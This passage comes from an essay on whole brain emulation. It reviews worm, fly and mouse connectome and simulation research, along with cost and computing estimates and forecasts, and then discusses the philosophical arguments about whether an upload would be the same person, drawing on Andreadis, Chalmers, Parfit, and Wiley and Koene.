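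That makes it hard to call BAAIWorm an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, and call a model that reproduces only the outward results a simulation. Many different sets of synapses might produce the same zigzag, and they would then make the worm behave differently in some situation that nobody used to fit the model.

A team led by Simeon trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modeling the worms' biology. The networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The team estimated that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from around 8,400 worms.

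The most damaging result for wiring maps comes from Randi and colleagues, who used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Many of the rapid effects seem to depend on neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that are missing from all the worm simulations Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed. The worm results support the roadmap's judgement that undiscovered signalling chemicals of this sort were "very likely" to be needed, but cast serious doubt on its view that adding them would be only a "minor" problem.

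These findings don't apply directly to people. Many of the worm's neurons send graded signals where human neurons fire in spikes, and the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses. The failure is also partly due to a lack of measurements. Haspel and colleagues proposed in 2023 to work out the input and output of every neuron in the worm by systematically disturbing the neurons over thousands of hours of experiments. These experiments are nearly the same as Hayworth's side experiments, and nobody has finished them even for the worm, whose brain is the simplest anyone has mapped.

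### Flies, mice and people

Brain mapping has advanced much faster than simulation. By autumn 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had complete, corrected connectomes of an adult female fruit fly's brain and of a male's entire central nervous system. Models built on the fly's wiring successfully predicted how neurons respond and what circuits do in feeding and grooming. This is the best evidence that wiring carries a lot of the information an emulation needs, although predicting what a circuit does is still far from reproducing a particular fly.

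The largest dense map of a mammal's brain tissue covered one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to mapping brains. Reconstructing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre.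 If that holds for a whole brain, mapping a mouse's would cost perhaps half a billion dollars.

Simulating a mouse brain also looks manageable. It would take an estimated 10¹⁴ or so operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. One of the best current chips is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second and a few petabytes for a human brain. These estimates assume very simple neurons with at most five compartments each, whereas neurons at the roadmap's level 5 have about 10,000. Teams have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but they did so to test the computing systems, using simplified neurons and no actual person's wiring.

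The best recordings of neural activity in mice cover about a million neurons, around 1 per cent of the brain, and physical limits make complete recordings of a mammal's brain unlikely for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a mouse or a person will therefore have to infer most of the neurons' behaviour from the brain's structure. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. They say the question of which biological details an emulation needs, which the Oxford workshop left open, is also unsolved.

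### The roadmap's forecast and Knapp's

Most estimates made after the roadmap put emulation further off than it did. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, called it "far outside current capabilities". According to the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum in *Everything and More* (2022), Sandberg put the chance of success by 2064 at 50 per cent. Mandelbaum thought even that date too early if an emulation has to copy a brain molecule for molecule. Hayworth wrote in Skeptic's *Mind Uploading* that he was not predicting success within the next few decades, and elsewhere he spoke of the knowledge neuroscientists should have by 2100 or 2200. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a more hopeful estimate of "likely a few decades away".

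The fly connectomes, the falling cost of tracing and the modest computing needs of simple models all support Sandberg and Bostrom. They said that machinery and money would bring progress on some parts of the problem, and that progress is happening. The worm supports Knapp, or at least the argument he made about AI, which rested on how little we know. Almost forty years after the worm's wiring diagram appeared, computing power was plentiful, and the obstacle to emulating it was that nobody knew enough about what its neurons and synapses do.

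Anissimov attributed to Knapp the view that emulation would take long enough for a galactic empire to rise and fall, and none of this evidence comes close to supporting that. Forty years of slow progress on a worm is weak evidence about the next thousand years, especially when Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom also expected that powerful AI could greatly speed up neuroscience. But participants in the davidad dialogue thought AI would help least with building equipment, running experiments and working out what a failed model lacks, and experiments are what the worm's modellers lack most.

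The mid-century forecast holds only if level 5 is detailed enough. The roadmap suggests testing this by training an invertebrate before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. By autumn 2025, nobody had built a worm model that could take this test. A success would strengthen the roadmap's case more than faster computers would. If careful attempts kept failing at level 5, the forecast would have to move to the later dates the roadmap gives for more detailed levels.

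## Whether an upload would be the same person

No statement by Knapp on personal identity, meaning what makes someone the same person over time, has turned up in his 2011 comments or in Anissimov's remark about his column on uploading. Athena Andreadis was the one who raised it in that year's argument, in the essay she reprinted after reading Stross.

### Andreadis's objection

Andreadis considered two ways in which people might live forever and still recognise themselves. They could keep their brains working indefinitely, or they could move into a new container. In her essay on Astrogator's Logs she said that the first might eventually become feasible and that the second was impossible. Her reasoning runs roughly like this:

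1. A mind is an emergent property of one particular brain.
2. So a mind continues only if its brain does.
3. Uploading leaves the brain behind.
4. So the original person dies, whatever the upload believes about itself.

She added that as soon as the new person became conscious, they would begin to diverge from the old one. She said uploading would be an excellent way to leave a "clone-like descendant", but it would not make anyone immortal. In her Futurismic comment correcting Raven, she wrote that her arguments were "specifically about the impossibility of individual continuity via uploading", and that any consciousness on another substrate would differ from the biological kind.

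Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. A wave is a property of the water it passes through, yet the same wave continues through different water. Minds may differ from waves in this respect, but Andreadis doesn't say why. Divergence can't be the reason, since everybody diverges from the person they were last year. She also said that the original would be aware of dying, which needn't be true if a surgeon anaesthetises the patient first.

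She did accept one kind of replacement. Doctors might introduce embryonic stem cells into a living brain and coax them into becoming neurons with the right connections. To keep consciousness continuous, each round would have to be small and so slow that the new cells might never catch up. She also corrected the popular argument that people replace their cells all the time and remain themselves. Neurons are mostly an exception, because people lose them steadily and grow very few new ones, although the matter inside a neuron does turn over.

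This concession weakens her case. If someone can survive the replacement of their neurons by new cells, then their survival doesn't depend on any particular set of neurons. She would have to argue that the replacements must be biological or that they must be made gradually.

### Three ways to upload

In *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three procedures that help separate these possibilities. Destructive uploading is much like the slicing and scanning that Sandberg and Bostrom expected. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and take over their work, until no original neurons remain. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records the brain in enough detail to copy it and leaves it intact. Chalmers foresaw no technology that could do this in the near future.

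The gradual version goes back at least to Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), in which a robot surgeon simulates a few neurons at a time and overrides the real ones while the rest of the brain works normally. The New Atlantis quotes Moravec's conclusion that "you should experience no difference".

Chalmers divides the question of survival into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be him. He uses gradual uploading to answer the first. If each device does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, the patient's behaviour never changes, and consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade, or persist. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny component would have ended a full mental life. If it faded, some people would see only in black and white and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness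 would persist. The patients' own reports can't support this conclusion, any more than an emulation's could. His argument depends on how strange it would be for a working mind to be so badly wrong about its own experience.

Even if Chalmers is right about consciousness, an upload might not be the same person as the original. He imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. Two people can therefore have the same organisation without being the same person, so Andreadis could accept everything Chalmers says about consciousness and keep her objection.

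Philosophers disagree about what else survival requires. On biological theories, a person survives only if the brain or the organism does. Psychological theories require the right continuity of memories and other mental states. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent leaned towards a psychological view and 17 per cent towards a biological one. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. In response, 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. Survival was the choice of 67 per cent of those with a psychological view and 12 per cent of those with a biological view.

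### When the original is still there

Chalmers's argument against survival starts with a case of nondestructive uploading. A machine scans Dave without harming him, and afterward there are two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original brain and body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer.

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave then, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
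3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise rests on how people would naturally treat the two. BioDave would go home to Dave's house and friends, and most people would think he had the right to. DigiDave might have rights of his own, but he would seem to be a copy. The second premise is that destroying a brain can't improve anyone else's claim to be Dave. If the process that made DigiDave didn't turn him into Dave while BioDave was alive, it is odd to think that killing BioDave would.

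A closest-continuer theorist rejects the second premise. On this view, BioDave is Dave's closest continuer while he exists, and DigiDave is once BioDave is gone. The problem is that DigiDave's identity then depends on events outside him. Without changing at all, he would become Dave if a technician elsewhere destroyed BioDave's brain.

Rejecting the first premise outright is worse, because it means accepting that DigiDave is Dave. BioDave has at least as good a claim to being Dave, so he must be Dave too, which makes BioDave and DigiDave the same person. But the two may by now be doing different things, so it is hard to see how they could be one person.

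The remaining reply, which Chalmers thinks is the optimist's best, treats the scan as fission. It comes from Derek Parfit's discussion of a brain whose two hemispheres go on living in separate bodies. Parfit held that the original person is identical to neither of the resulting people but survives as both, and that survival is what matters. An optimist who applies this view to Dave can accept the argument's claim about strict identity but deny that it should worry him.

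The awkward question of who would get the house after fission is only weak support for the first premise. A court would need some rule for dividing Dave's property, and favouring the claimant with Dave's body would be convenient whether or not he had the better claim to be Dave. A harder problem is that BioDave, on meeting a healthy DigiDave, would still have good reason to object to being killed. By then he has had experiences that DigiDave lacks, and his death would end a life that nobody else is living. If the scan itself destroys the brain, no such second life begins. Andreadis's objection is therefore very strong against copying people and killing the originals later, but weaker against the destructive scan that the roadmap describes.

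### Replacing one per cent a month

Chalmers's argument for survival starts with gradual replacement. Every month for 100 months, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that works in exactly the same way. Dave₁ is the person after the first month, and so on up to Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left.

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's.
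2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second premise applies an ordinary rule of identity, that if a is b and b is c, then a is c. A critic who denies the first premise has to say that replacing 1 per cent of a brain can kill someone. Chalmers can then make the steps smaller until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron can kill. In that case, the ordinary death of neurons might be killing people without anyone noticing.

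A critic might answer that this is a slippery slope. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no single grain makes the difference, but eventually the heap is gone. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and the surgeons kill Dave slowly. Chalmers replies that the same reasoning would cast doubt on everyone's survival, since the matter in people's brains changes over the years. He thinks the case for survival is strongest if Dave stays conscious throughout, because an unbroken stream of consciousness is very strong evidence of a single person.

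So far the argument covers only gradual uploading. Chalmers extends it to destructive uploading by speeding up the replacement. If Dave can survive replacement over years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is instant destructive uploading.

The main objection to that last step is that the partly replaced brains may be what carries Dave's identity from the old brain to the new one. A ship whose owners change its planks one by one is plausibly the same ship at the end, even if they finish within days, whereas a replica built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Chalmers considers this the pessimist's best reply. Until the very end, speeding up the replacement still leaves a period when old and new parts work together as one brain. But a pessimist still has to explain why a few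 seconds of overlap should make the difference between life and death. The ship comparison doesn't help much with that, because people can settle by convention which ship is which, but it is much harder to believe that convention settles whether Dave is dead.

Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival.

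### Wiley and Koene's reply

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this preference for the gradual method is a mistake. They suppose that both methods work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They then compare each with a third procedure, in which a device sits beside every neuron and a switch makes all the devices take over at once.

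Scanning a brain and building the new one across the room differs from flipping the switch mainly in distance. Even replacement in place moves each neuron's function slightly, because the devices are some 10 to 100 microns from the neurons. If a person survives a move of microns but not one of metres, there must be either a sharp cutoff somewhere between or a range of distances that yield a blend of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene find both possibilities absurd, and their argument about distance is convincing.

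Flipping the switch differs from slow replacement only in speed, and they argue that a cutoff in speed is just as arbitrary. They also point out that even slow replacement would have to be fast. Finishing in 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and even Chalmers's schedule of 100 months, spread evenly over 10¹¹ neurons, means replacing nearly 400 a second.

They answer the objection from duplicates in two ways. First, they argue that replacement in place can produce duplicates too, since the devices that learn to imitate Dave's neurons could form a second brain and leave the first one running. If the mere possibility of a duplicate ruled out survival, it would also rule out survival through gradual uploading. Second, they argue that identity can branch, so BioDave and DigiDave are equally descendants of Dave and neither is the real one. This goes further than Parfit,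 who kept the word "identity" for relations that can't branch.

The first answer shows only that any objection based on duplicates applies equally to both methods. A pessimist could reject both, and Wiley and Koene accept that their comparison doesn't prove that anyone survives. They favour survival for other reasons, one being that every copy of a book contains the same book. But the book analogy doesn't quite fit people, because Chalmers's twin has the same pattern as Chalmers and is somebody else.

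Wiley and Koene's argument about speed also relies too heavily on the end product being identical. Two chairs can match atom for atom even if only one belonged to someone's grandmother. Nobody could detect this difference by examining the chairs, but it is real, and identity over time depends partly on history. Wiley and Koene say that a link between identity and speed of replacement would be undetectable, so they prefer the simpler theory without it. That fairly puts the burden of proof on the pessimist, but it doesn't refute the view that a person has to pass through the intermediate stages.

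### Identity in the roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom excluded identity from the Oxford workshop, along with ethics and theories of mind. Their roadmap includes it as the last in a series of success criteria, which are separate from the levels of biological detail. Criterion 5 is individual brain emulation. The criteria after it are filling a social role (6a), having the same kind of experiences as the original (6b) and "personal identity emulation" (6c), which requires the emulation to be a continuation of the original mind.

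Criterion 6c allows either numerical identity or a "surviving continuer", so an emulation could meet it on Parfit's view without strictly being the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom add the practical test that the person facing the scan should be able to care rationally about the emulation's future as their own. They call all three parts of criterion 6 poorly understood and say they will mainly examine criteria 1 to 5. They also say that an exact material copy of a brain would appear to meet every criterion except possibly 6c.

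Their technical case therefore doesn't depend on any answer about identity, because none of its assumptions about computation, scale separation or the brain's components concerns who the emulation is. Even if Andreadis is right, an emulation could still remember Dave's childhood, do his job and serve neuroscientists as an experimental subject. The personal benefit that the roadmap mentions, back-up copies and "digital immortality", does depend on identity, and Sandberg and Bostrom make it conditional on meeting concerns about identity.

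They also suggest that emulation would test ideas in the philosophy of identity, but it is hard to see how it could test this one. A perfect emulation of Dave would say it was Dave whichever theory was true. Chalmers expects that if gradual uploading became common, most people would come to regard it as survival, because their friends would seem unchanged. He may well be right, but their belief wouldn't show that their friends had survived.

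The question is already practical for the few people who arrange to have their brains frozen at death, because they can leave instructions about what to do with the brain. Chalmers thinks that reviving the brain itself would be like waking someone from a long coma, whereas scanning it raises all the doubts about destructive uploading. Someone who agreed with Andreadis would have reason to forbid the scan even if they were certain the emulation would work.
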